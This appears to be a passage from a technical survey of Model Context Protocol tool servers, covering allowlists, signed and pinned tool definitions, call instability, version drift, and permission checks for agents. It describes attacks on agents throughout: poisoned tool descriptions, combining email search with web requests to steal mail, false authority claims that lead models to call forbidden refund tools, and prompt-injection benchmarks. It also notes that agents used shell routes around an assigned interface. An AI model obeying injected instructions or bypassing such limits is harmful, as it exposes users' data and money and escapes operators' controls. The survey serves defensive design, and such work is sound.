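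A sensible policy is to let labels from an unknown server add checks but never remove them. If the server marks a tool as destructive, an extra warning does little harm even if the label is wrong. The host should still ask for confirmation when the server marks a tool as read-only. Labels are more useful on a company's own servers, where it controls both the labels and the code.

Even a correct label can mislead, because a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool that searches a user's email changes nothing, but if the agent also has a tool that sends web requests, an attacker can combine the two to steal the emails found.

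### Restoring some of the certainty of a fixed list

The simplest control is an allowlist of the tools that the agent may call on each server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes one for Google's Gmail server. The list permits tools for reading and drafting mail, such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. The host refuses any other call before it reaches the network, even if the server offers a tool that deletes the whole mailbox. This restores a closed set of tool names, but someone has to approve each useful new tool by hand.

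The host should also apply the allowlist before it shows the tools to the model. In Metere's design, the model still chooses from the server's own list, and the allowlist only blocks calls. This leaves a gap because the model can still read a blocked tool's description, and a poisoned description causes harm through the agent's other tools.

An allowlist of names doesn't fix the definitions behind them. The server's operator can rewrite the description of `create_draft`, and the name will still match. The host can guard against this by pinning each definition. It stores a hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes) of the approved description and schema, and blocks the tool if a newly fetched definition has a different hash. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning but didn't test it. Pinning restores the stability of a fixed list, but even a corrected spelling mistake blocks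 the tool until somebody approves the new text. It also gives no protection if the definition was already malicious when the host stored its hash, so someone still has to read each definition before the host pins it.

Automatic scanning can help with that first reading. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Legitimate guidance can look much like malicious instructions, so a stricter scanner would probably reject more legitimate tools.

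Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which adds proof of who wrote a tool definition. The provider signs each definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. If a definition changes, the provider must sign a new version and the user must approve it again. A copy of the company's document scanner would fail the signature check, provided the host knows the company's real public key and the attacker hasn't stolen its private key. But a signature shows only who wrote the text, so an attacker can still sign a poisoned definition with their own key.

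Signing is also more burdensome than pinning. Providers have to protect their keys, hosts need code to verify signatures, and users see more approval requests. The checks add some delay and do little good until many providers and hosts adopt them. Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration but report no measurements of its security or speed.

With attested admission, the host checks a server before the agent uses any of its tools. In Metere's version, the server publishes a signed document that states its identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host checks that the signer's key is on its list of trusted keys and that the signer has the authority to vouch for that level of sensitivity. If the document lists addresses, the host also checks that the server is at one of them. The organisation thus decides in advance which outside servers its agents may use, much as it would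 when choosing code for a fixed interface. It also logs every decision.

Metere, whose company makes the system, had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names, and the host rejected all of them. This was almost certain because the allowlist accepts only exact matches. The admission check doesn't detect later changes to a permitted tool's definition, so Metere recommends monitoring those separately. The system's biggest practical drawback is that server operators have to publish the signed document. Google doesn't, so the host uses a locally signed configuration for Gmail.

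The more of these controls a team adopts, the less it gains from automatic discovery, because a person has to approve each change before the agent can use it. That trade-off is reasonable for a tool that moves money, but probably not for a weather lookup.

### The limits of a fixed list

A fixed list keeps out malicious changes, but it also delays useful ones because developers must keep updating the hand-written connectors behind it. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this approach unscalable in *Systematization of Knowledge*. If a payment company renames a field in its service, the host's function may fail until the host's developers correct it and release a new version. With MCP, the payment company can update its own server, and every host gets the new definition the next time it fetches the list.

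Large lists also fill the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. 500 function definitions of 200 tokens each take up 100,000 tokens before the user types anything. A longer list also makes it harder for the model to choose correctly, which is why OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 functions. MCP doesn't solve this and can make it worse, because a host that merges lists from several servers quickly collects hundreds of tools. With or without MCP, the host can wait to load each definition until the model needs it. The designer then knows every function the model could be offered, but not which ones will be in its context when it makes a particular choice.

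Finally, a reviewed function may depend on code that the team hasn't checked. Suppose a developer writes a narrow function, `send_receipt(order_id)`, which sends email through an npm package. If the package's publisher adds a line like the one in `postmark-mcp`, the function will send a copy of every receipt to a stranger, even though its own source code and schema haven't changed. The developer can reduce this risk by locking the package to an exact version, so that a malicious update has no effect until somebody installs it. An organisation can do the same with an MCP server it runs itself, but the outside operator of a remote server decides when new code goes live.

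## Why the same call can behave differently from one run to the next

Call stability is the degree to which the same request yields the same tool, arguments and effect each time. Without it, a successful test is weak evidence of what the live system will do, which is a serious problem if nobody can undo the action.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to create a private code repository. The agent might choose the wrong tool or leave out the privacy setting. The connection might drop halfway, so that nobody knows whether the repository exists. Or the agent might make exactly the same call as last week and get a public repository, because the server's operator has since installed a different version. Fixing one of these three problems often doesn't fix the others.

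### When the model chooses differently

*A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that turns news articles into podcasts and publishes the scripts on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its last step opens a pull request, a proposal to add files to a project. At first an agent did this through GitHub's MCP server. The agent made ambiguous tool choices, filled in arguments inconsistently and sometimes failed in ways the researchers couldn't reproduce. In one logged error, it asked for a file on a branch (a separate line of work within the project) that didn't exist yet. The researchers rewrote the agent's instructions repeatedly and added a recovery procedure for that error, but the behaviour remained unstable.

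Bandara and colleagues then replaced the MCP server with a single function, `create_github_pr`, which adds the file to a new or existing branch and opens the pull request. This was more predictable, but the model still had to write the function's arguments, so they removed the model from this step. The workflow's ordinary code now calls the function with the repository's name, a branch name built from the date and time, and the finished script, which models still write. They recommend calling functions directly from code for any operation that needs no language reasoning, such as a database write.

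This is one workflow, and the account gives no failure counts for the step before or after the changes. It also doesn't isolate the effect of switching from MCP to function calling, because the new function reduced a long list of tools to one and moved the order of the steps from the model into code. An MCP server that offered only `create_github_pr` might have worked just as well. Another agent in the same project used no MCP server and had two ordinary functions, one for extracting a web page and one for publishing it. It often called only one of them or called them in the wrong order. The researchers fixed that by giving each function its own agent.

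A controlled test on a very similar job found no overall difference in failures between MCP and the command line. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had agents find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. They used five models and seven ready-made hosts, such as Claude Code and Codex. Five of the hosts could work through either GitHub's MCP server, which has 44 tools, or a command line. Agents failed 3 of 19 runs with each interface. When the researchers repeated the runs that used locally served models, agents completed 25 of 29 with each.

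With the smallest model excluded, the command line failed in 1 of 14 runs and MCP in 3 of 14. In the repeats, the command line failed in none of 14 and MCP in 3 of 15. But the researchers chose to exclude that model after seeing the results, and all three MCP failures in the repeats came from one pairing of host and model. The study also compared MCP with a shell, so it doesn't show how a narrow function like `create_github_pr` would have performed.

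Agents didn't always use the interface they had been given. In a companion experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached the MCP server in 21 runs but left other routes to the repository open. Only six used the MCP tools exclusively, and another six did the whole job with shell commands. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Removing the credentials for the other route worked better: 11 of 17 recorded MCP runs then used only the MCP tools. A limit inside one tool therefore doesn't restrict an agent that can reach the same system another way.

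### Accuracy with and without MCP

In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 25 sets of questions, with and without access to MCP tools such as web search. Accuracy was on average 9.5% lower with MCP, falling by 1.4% on knowledge questions, 10.2% on reasoning and 17% on writing code. The models also processed 3.25 to 236.5 times as much input.

These figures compare MCP with no tools at all, so they don't show that MCP is worse than function calling. The questions came from standard tests that a model can answer unaided, so the search results were often a distraction. The models are also old, and one of them, GPT-4, did slightly better at reasoning and coding with MCP.

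The same study shows that a model's decision to call a tool can depend heavily on the conversation. On questions that required outside information, such as today's weather, GPT-4 made an appropriate call in 10% of cases at the first turn and 34% after a follow-up message. Claude 4 went from 38% to 86%. A tester who tries only one of these conditions could badly misjudge how often the model will call the tool in practice.

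MCP tools help more when a task needs them. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents that operate a computer through its screen were generally more accurate and needed fewer steps when they also had MCP tools. Their accuracy dropped sharply on tasks with many available tools, though those tasks were also harder for agents that had only the screen.

The length of the tool list also matters without MCP. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two studies in which function-calling accuracy fell as lists grew or as similar tools were added.

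How the host presents the tools to the model can matter even more. *MCPVerse* (2025) offered models the same MCP tools either through their built-in function calling or as text in the prompt. In the harder of its two settings, which had more tools, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.4 with function calling and 15.1 with text. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 52.1 and 41.4 respectively. A team with unreliable calls should therefore check how its host passes the tools to the model before blaming MCP.

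### Typed function calls vary too

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models, for 1,140 runs. The models used their built-in function calling with ten simulated tools. These tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so any variation came from the model.

Yagubyan scored how consistent two runs were in their tools and in their arguments, each from 0 to 1. The tool score falls with each change needed to turn one run's sequence of tools into the other's. If one run calls three tools and the other skips one of them, the score is two thirds. The argument score is the number of identical field-and-value pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. Two searches for "budget", one limited to 10 results and the other to 20, share one of three distinct pairs, so they score one third.

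The average score was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. The argument score was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clear ones. Strict mode would keep all of these calls valid, but it would not make them the same.

Where the sequence of tools was most stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was least stable. Variation in arguments did not predict failure, because much of it consisted of different search phrases or message wording. Two search phrases may find the same email. Variation in arguments matters more in a payment tool, where it could change a refund from $20 to $200.

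Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Even at zero, a hosted model isn't fully repeatable. *MemCode* (2026) reports six identical runs of GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions at temperature zero, in which the number of correct answers varied by up to 13. The questions tested memory, not tool calls, and some of the variation may come from the automatic grading. But the totals could also hide larger changes, since a newly correct answer cancels out a newly wrong one.

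Users also word the same request differently. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B switched between calling a tool and not calling one on 85% of graph problems when the wording changed. Mistral-Small-24B switched on 38% of them, although its overall rate of tool calls varied by only 6 percentage points. An operator who monitors only the overall rate would miss nearly all of this switching.

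The wording of the tool's definition has a similar effect. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits to a tool's description raised the tool's use more than tenfold. A server's operator can therefore redirect an agent's calls, even unintentionally, without changing any code.

### When the connection or the server fails

A good call can still fail after it leaves the model. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classified 833 confirmed faults that developers reported in public MCP server projects. Faults in tools were the most common, at 23%, including tools missing from the server's list, tools that never finished and results that never reached the model. Mismatches between data and schemas made up 17.6%, and faults in stored state or configuration about 17%.

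Some servers reported success for calls that had failed. The host then has no error to handle, and the model may tell the user that the job is done. An empty result can also mislead. One server found nothing when a request spelled a link between notes as `part_of`, although `part-of` found matching notes. An agent would reasonably conclude that there were no such notes.

Of 55 MCP server developers in a survey, 73% had met faults in running tools and 67% in returning results. The study's 833 faults came from the projects with the most fault reports, so the percentages show what goes wrong but not how often servers fail. The study also did not compare MCP servers with built-in functions. A function inside the host avoids some of these faults, such as a server printing ordinary output into the stream reserved for protocol messages, but it can still time out or mishandle an unexpected empty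 value.

Timeouts are especially awkward for write tools. If a refund call gets no reply, the bank may have paid the refund or may never have received the request. Trying again could pay the customer twice, as it could with a fixed function that contacts the bank over a network. The host should look up the refund before it tries again, or use a function that can safely be repeated. Endless retries are also expensive. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that failed calls could start loops in which the host kept resending the whole conversation, and recommends software that detects and stops such loops.

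A faulty setup can look like an unreliable model. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' configurations, the MCP server started with the name of a credential instead of the credential itself, and GitHub refused every call. The run's cost looked normal, the task was partly finished and the record showed no error. The problem appeared only in the agent's closing message. After the credential was corrected, the same configuration succeeded in all three runs. The researchers also checked the branch, the file and the pull request directly on GitHub rather than trusting agents' reports of success. Operators can do the same after any important write.

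### When the code behind the call changes

A call's effect can also change even when the model, the connection and the server all work correctly. Kim and Kang (2026) call this schema-epoch drift in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. They define an epoch as one combination of a tool's definition, the code that runs it and the settings that affect its security. Drift occurs when the model writes a call under one epoch and the call runs under another that gives it a different effect.

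Their main example is GitHub's MCP server, whose `create_repository` tool has an optional field named `private`. If a call leaves the field out, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 a public one. The failure happens as follows:

1. The host fetches the tool's definition from version 1.4 and shows it to the model.
2. A user asks for a private repository called "project-x". The model supplies only the name, which is correct under version 1.4.
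3. The call waits, perhaps for a person's approval.
4. Meanwhile the operator goes back to version 1.3, or a load balancer (software that shares out requests among copies of a server) picks a copy that still runs it.
5. Version 1.3 receives the same valid call and creates a public repository.

The person approved a private repository, and checking the call's text can't reveal a problem. Kim and Kang confirmed both effects using the real server software, with a local recorder in place of GitHub so they didn't expose any actual code.

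Comparing definitions would reveal the change in GitHub's tool, but not every change. Two releases of a reference server for the version-control program Git have the same relevant definition, but when given one particular argument, the older release creates a file and the newer one rejects the call. A host that pins definitions by their hashes would treat both releases as the same. In the read-only mode of DBHub, a database server, version 0.22.2 still let a call change the database, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call.

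To test whether a complete system would let this happen, Kim and Kang built a tool whose calls could go to a harmless or a protected recipient. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a definition that made the harmless recipient the default, and the model wrote a call with no arguments. While the call waited for permission, the researchers changed the default to the protected recipient and notified the host that the tool list had changed. The host kept the old call, and all 12 held calls went to the protected recipient. In six comparison runs, with either no change or a compatible one, the calls went to the harmless recipient. Two stricter controls stopped the call. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in an ordinary product, but not how often it does, because the researchers arranged the timing.

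### Tying a call to the version the model saw

Kim and Kang propose a rule they call formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the host records the arguments, the definition the model saw and the exact server release behind it. It can also record one successor release that may run this call. Later decisions can remove a release from this record but never add one. The original release has priority, and the successor may take over only after the original has shut down and all its unfinished work is settled. Just before the action, a check confirms that the software about to run is the recorded release.

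Before the host records a successor, someone has to establish that it would treat the call acceptably. A person can review it, or software can predict the call's effects from the successor's source code. In simplified notation, the automatic route needs

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects,

where ⊆ means "all included in". For "project-x", the permitted effect is to create a repository that is at most privately visible. The predicted effect under version 1.3 is a public repository if the call leaves out `private`, so the host doesn't record version 1.3 as a successor. If the call contains `private: true`, the prediction is a private repository and version 1.3 qualifies.

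The researchers compared this rule with three simpler policies on six approved calls that were still waiting when version 1.4 shut down and version 1.3 replaced it. Three of the calls included `private: true` and three omitted the field.

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
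| Block the replacement release for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow the replacement release for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

These results follow almost directly from the policies, so six calls are enough to illustrate the difference but are little evidence of general performance. Two of the simpler policies were just as safe. The new rule's advantage was saving three repeat approvals, which is useful for a busy service but hardly matters for a company that approves two such calls a day.

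The rule works only if the host, the gateway and the register of releases are trustworthy and no call can reach the tool without passing the final check. An attacker may control routing and the timing of updates but must not be able to forge credentials. The software that predicts effects must not overlook any. Kim and Kang rely on human reviewers to establish this last condition, and their system checks only whether the predicted effects are permitted. The rule also can't stop a prompt injection from producing a harmful call.

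The prediction software handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes and passed the other three to a person. On three cloud machines, the full system added about 10 milliseconds to a typical single call. With 32 calls at once, it handled 63% as many as an unprotected system. The full system stops all calls if the register is unavailable. MCP doesn't include the rule, so the prototype relies on a private extension that both the host and the gateway must support.

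### Whether fixed functions avoid the problem

A fixed function interface keeps a function's definition matched to its code as long as both ship in the same program, so the operator of an outside server can't change one without the other. A model that reads the definition in release 12 of the host, for example, runs the code from release 12.

The gap reopens if the host runs in several copies. During a rolling release, the operator replaces the copies one by one, so old and new code run side by side. A new copy might show the model a definition in which repositories are private by default, then save the call while a manager reviews it. If an old copy with a different default picks up the approved call, the repository could be public. This is the same failure as in GitHub's MCP server, but it can happen without MCP.

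A remote service can also change while the code of the function that calls it stays the same. If a developer writes `create_repository(name)` and sends GitHub only the name, GitHub's default determines who can see the repository, and the developer does not control that default.

Code can still rely on default values after the model is removed. In Bandara and colleagues' final workflow, the code calls `create_github_pr` without naming the branch that should receive the changes, so the function uses its default, "master". If a later release changes that default, the same line of code will send its pull requests to a different branch. Fixed functions make such changes easier to find, because the team can read both sides of the call in its own code, but the team still has to check for them.

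### Making the effect of a call more predictable

The easiest remedy is to pass every argument that affects security explicitly. In Kim and Kang's tests, `private: true` produced a private repository under both versions of GitHub's server. A designer can make the field required in the schema, or have the function's code set it so that the model cannot change it. Making the field required is not enough if it accepts null, because a default may then apply. The function should reject a call with a missing or null value instead of silently choosing a value.

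An explicit argument helps only if the receiving software uses it. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 of Microsoft's Azure MCP server introduced an option that controls access from public networks. The previous version doesn't recognise the option and leaves public access enabled. The Git and DBHub cases didn't depend on a missing argument. For changes like these, the operator needs to pin the exact server version and its settings. When several copies run at once, the operator can also route each user's requests to the same copy (sticky routing), which removed the mismatch in Kim and Kang's test with GitHub's server.

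Instructions to the model are a weak substitute. In another test, the model did write safe explicit arguments, but 9 of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose definition the model had seen. In eight trials, asking the model to reread the definition never made the host fetch a new copy.

Pinning also has to cover calls that are waiting for approval. A simple policy, the first in the table, is to cancel all pending approvals when a new release goes live and have the model write those calls again from the new definitions. This repeats some work, but not much if there are only a few costly or irreversible actions a day. A bank with thousands of pending calls would have more reason to consider a system like Kim and Kang's.

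### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changes

Under the previous revision, a host and a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that tied the host to one copy of the server. Owotogbe and colleagues collected their data in September 2025, when this was still the design. In their survey, 36% of developers had encountered faults when starting a session, and the same share had encountered lost, stale or otherwise faulty session numbers. The July revision removed both sessions and the handshake, so servers that adopt it should have fewer of these faults.

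The same change could make drift more common. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement, an operator can now put a remote server behind a simple load balancer that sends each request to the next copy in turn. During a rolling release, the host may then get its tool list from a new copy and send the call to an old one. Kim and Kang created this situation with two old and two new copies of GitHub's server, and every call that omitted `private` and reached an old copy requested a public repository. Operators can still use sticky routing, but the protocol no longer gives them a reason to. The version number in each request identifies the revision of MCP, not the release of the server's tools.

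Applications that need to keep state between calls can now pass an identifier. In the announcement's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model includes when it adds an item. This makes the state visible to the model, which the maintainers regard as an advantage. However, the model can get the identifier wrong, and schema validation would not catch a valid identifier for the wrong basket.

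The revision also came with a rule that the maintainers must wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before they can remove it. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal, they must also document how users should migrate, or state that no migration is needed. According to the API company Zuplo, the minimum can be cut to ninety days for security reasons. The July revision removed sessions and the handshake without any such notice period. The maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes like these to be the norm.

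This gives developers of hosts and servers more time to adapt to changes in MCP itself. But the MCP policy covers only features of the core specification, such as messages and transports. It doesn't cover the tools on a server or their default values, so a server's operator can still change `private` from true to false without notice and not break the policy.

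## Where the permission check is made

A call can have the same effect every time and still be one the agent should never make. To prevent such calls, somebody has to write down what each caller may do, and software has to check every call against those rules before it takes effect. Where the software makes this check determines which facts it can use and how easily a call can bypass it.

The rule has four inputs: the caller *p*, the tool *t*, the arguments *a* and the context *c*, which covers everything else that matters, such as earlier calls and the state of the equipment. The software should allow a call only if all of these conditions hold:

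- *p* has a grant for *t*.
- *a* is within the limits for *p* and *t*.
- *c* meets the preconditions for *t*.

If the software can't evaluate a condition, for example because a record is unavailable, it should refuse the call.

### A limit on voltage changes

Suppose an agent helps an electricity company keep its network's voltage steady. The agent can call `change_setpoint(device, percent)` to raise or lower a device's target voltage. The company allows a change of at most 2% per call and 5% in any hour. Both are percentages of the device's nominal voltage, so changes add up.

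Let *x* be the requested change and *S* the total size of the changes to that device in the past hour. For an agent with a grant for the function, the rule is

|*x*| ≤ 2 and *S* + |*x*| ≤ 5.

| Requested change | Total in the past hour | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 4% | Refuse, over the limit per call |
| 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | Allow |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% | Allow |
| 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% | Allow |
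| 1.5% | 4.5% | 6% | Refuse, over the hourly limit |

A schema could at best catch the 4% call, by restricting `percent` to between −2 and 2. It can't catch the last call, because only a record of earlier changes distinguishes that call from the three before it, which have identical text.

The record has to cover a rolling hour. If the count restarted on the hour, the agent could make three changes at 9:55 and three more at 10:00, for a total of 9% in five minutes.

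Two agents working at once can also defeat the hourly limit. Suppose the total is 3% and both request another 1.5% at the same moment. Each check reads 3%, calculates 4.5% and allows the call, and the total reaches 6%. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorisation, because the system acts on a decision after the facts behind it have changed. A lock prevents this by letting only one call at a time go through the check and take effect, but unrelated calls then have to wait. Peng and Wu's prototype instead protects only the records that a rule depends on. For a substation with a few changes an hour, the lock is probably good enough.

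The company must also decide how to count a call that fails. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that can limit both argument values and the number of calls. The system deducts each permitted call from the quota before the tool runs and never restores it, because a tool that reports a failure may still have had an effect. In the voltage example, a change would count towards the 5% even if the device never replied. This is safer, but a few lost messages could use up the hour's allowance.

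*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) shows how much a check can miss without a record of earlier requests. In a test with 500 financial requests, each valid by itself, a check that assessed every request separately approved all 500. When the same scoring also took earlier requests into account, the check approved only two without referring them to a person. An earlier version of Fernandez's system also refused legitimate calls, because frequent harmless work in one area raised the agent's risk score in others. The voltage rule avoids this by keeping a separate total for each device.

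### Four places to put a limit

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, find that a permission check close to the target system has more power to stop a call but less information about the task than one close to the model. They recommend checks at several points.

| Place | What it can enforce in the voltage example | Main weakness |
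|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing for certain | The model may not follow it |
| List of tools the model receives | Whether the agent can request voltage changes at all | It ignores the arguments |
| Check on each call, in the host or a gateway | Both limits, if it keeps a record | It misses calls that take another route |
| Target system | Both limits, for every route | It often identifies only the account, not the user or the task |

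### Instructions and filtered tool lists

The easiest limit to write is an instruction in the prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared such instructions with a proxy, a program between the agent and the tools that removes forbidden tools from the model's list.

Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and assigned each to a domain, such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent from one domain received a request that required a forbidden tool from another. The tasks were divided equally among four types: direct requests for the forbidden action, requests that implied it, requests that included a claim of special authority, and harmless requests that led to forbidden ones. The models received between 71 and 182 tools and had to call one.

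The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The first column gives results for models that had no instructions about which tools to avoid. Uppala's abstract wrongly says that they chose forbidden tools this often "even when explicitly instructed not to", and *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeats the mistake by citing the figures as results for "prompt-only control". Uppala's study never tested a role instruction alone, such as "you are a payments agent". In the allowlist condition, the prompt stated the agent's role, named every permitted tool and forbade all others.

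The allowlist worked well for Llama and poorly for Qwen. Claims of authority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 3.5. In tasks where the user made such a claim, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the allowlist. In one task without guidance, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to process an urgent $5,000 refund, and the model chose Stripe's refund tool.

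The models couldn't decline or ask a question, which probably raised these rates. They are also old, and Uppala tried only one wording of the allowlist. But newer models don't reliably refuse either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a 2026 paper on external enforcement, reports that GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden call in 100% of trials with a forged record in its input, while Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted none. An operator can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

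The zeros in the last column follow from the proxy's design. An analytics agent's list contains no payment tools, and if the model invents the name of one, the proxy checks permission again when the call is made and refuses it. As long as the proxy works and the tools have the right labels, no model could score above zero, so the 200 tasks provide no further evidence of safety. The proxy added a median of less than 2 milliseconds per request on a single local machine, far less than a model takes to respond.

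The result leaves misuse of permitted tools untested. A payments agent still has the refund tool, and the proxy does not check the amount or the recipient. In the voltage example, the proxy could hide `change_setpoint` from an agent that only writes reports, but it would let a control-room agent request a 4% change.

Either interface allows tools to be filtered by role. A host with fixed functions can omit a function's definition when it sends the others to the model, and an MCP server can return a tool list that depends on the caller's authorisation. In both cases, the software must also refuse calls to hidden tools. Instructions to the model are still useful because they reduce the number of calls that the software has to refuse.

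### Checking the arguments

Developers often have to add their own checks on the arguments in a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which gives agents payment functions. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the caller is allowed to use the particular values in a call.

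In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. The call had the right function name and a valid argument type, so LangChain ran it. This is direct evidence that a narrow, typed function isn't safe by itself.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list of approved accounts. ScopeGate can also limit amounts of money, but an early version of that check accepted "not a number" (NaN), a special value that software uses for undefined results, because any test of whether NaN is greater than the limit is false. In the voltage example, a rule that refuses changes above 2% would also let NaN through, while a rule that allows only values from −2 to 2 would stop it.

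The corrected version stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. The tests are small and assume that the operator supplies the approved list. If the agent could add accounts to the list, an attacker could get the agent to add the attacker's own account.

A fixed list of approved values is too rigid for some jobs, such as paying a new supplier. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a more flexible rule that lets a sensitive argument come from a specified field in a specified tool's result. The account number could then come from the company's supplier database but not from the text of an email.

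*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) also checks where arguments come from. The policy's author marks the user's request and selected application data as trusted, and free text from documents or tools as untrusted. The system records the values that each source supplies. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, the system blocks the payment. If the recipient also appears in the user's request, that check passes.

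Their sample banking policy for `send_money` shows how such a check fits into the wider rule. Before the system permits a payment, seven conditions must hold:

1. The system has not suspended the agent.
2. The policy covers the requested tool.
3. The recipient doesn't come only from untrusted text.
4. The agent has declared an allowed purpose, either paying a bill or sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score is at least 0.8.
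6. The agent already has permission to check the balance.
7. The new permission doesn't complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

The permission then covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a hijacked model can output whatever purpose the policy accepts.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks with prompt injections. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell by 2 to 7.2 percentage points.

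In some of the remaining attacks, the attacker wanted only a misleading text answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or passed values through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. A voltage policy could have a similar gap if it limited `percent` but not `device`, because an attacker could redirect a permitted change to the wrong equipment.

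Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves, using the benchmarks' descriptions of the tools and tasks, and ran each test once. They didn't test the system against attackers who adapt to it. A live deployment would therefore probably have more gaps in its policy, at least at first.

The trust score could also cause trouble in operation. A new agent starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal reduces its score by 30%. One refusal would leave it at 0.56, too low to send money under the sample policy, and it would need about 80 normal actions to recover. That may be reasonable for a bank, but in a control room one mistaken refusal could stop an agent from making a necessary voltage correction, so somebody has to be ready to take over.

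### Secret content and approved destinations

A tool call can contain a secret even when the caller is authorised, the tool is permitted and the destination is approved. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested this in a benchmark of MCP-style systems that run agents' tool calls.

Liu's rule requires an active grant that matches the caller, the operation, the scope and the actual resource. A person's approval can't replace a missing grant. Liu built the rule and seven other security requirements into both a central system and a gateway that works with a separate service. Each design blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate jobs. A weaker setup, which scanned tool descriptions and asked for approval but didn't use these grants, let 11 attacks through.

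Liu wrote the attacks around the requirements that the two designs enforce, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. They do show that the same checks can work in either design. When Liu removed the grant check from the central system, six of the attacks succeeded.

Tests with real MCP servers showed the limits of checking each call separately. Liu compared such checks with two ways of controlling secret content. A session limit stops the agent from passing anything on after it reads something sensitive. A sealed reference gives the model an identifier in place of the secret text, and the system moves the text only if the destination is allowed to receive it.

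| Action | Check on each call | Session limit | Sealed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to an approved web address | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Works | Refused | Works |
| Save a secret in a permitted private file | Works | Refused | Works |
| Send secret text that the model already has | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
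| Copy a secret that has no label or the wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

The check on each call misses the secret because it is based on who is sending the text and where it is going, and the grant doesn't cover where the text came from. The session limit stops the leak but also blocks legitimate work. Sealed references avoid that problem, but they don't help if the model already has the text or needs to read the secret to do its job.

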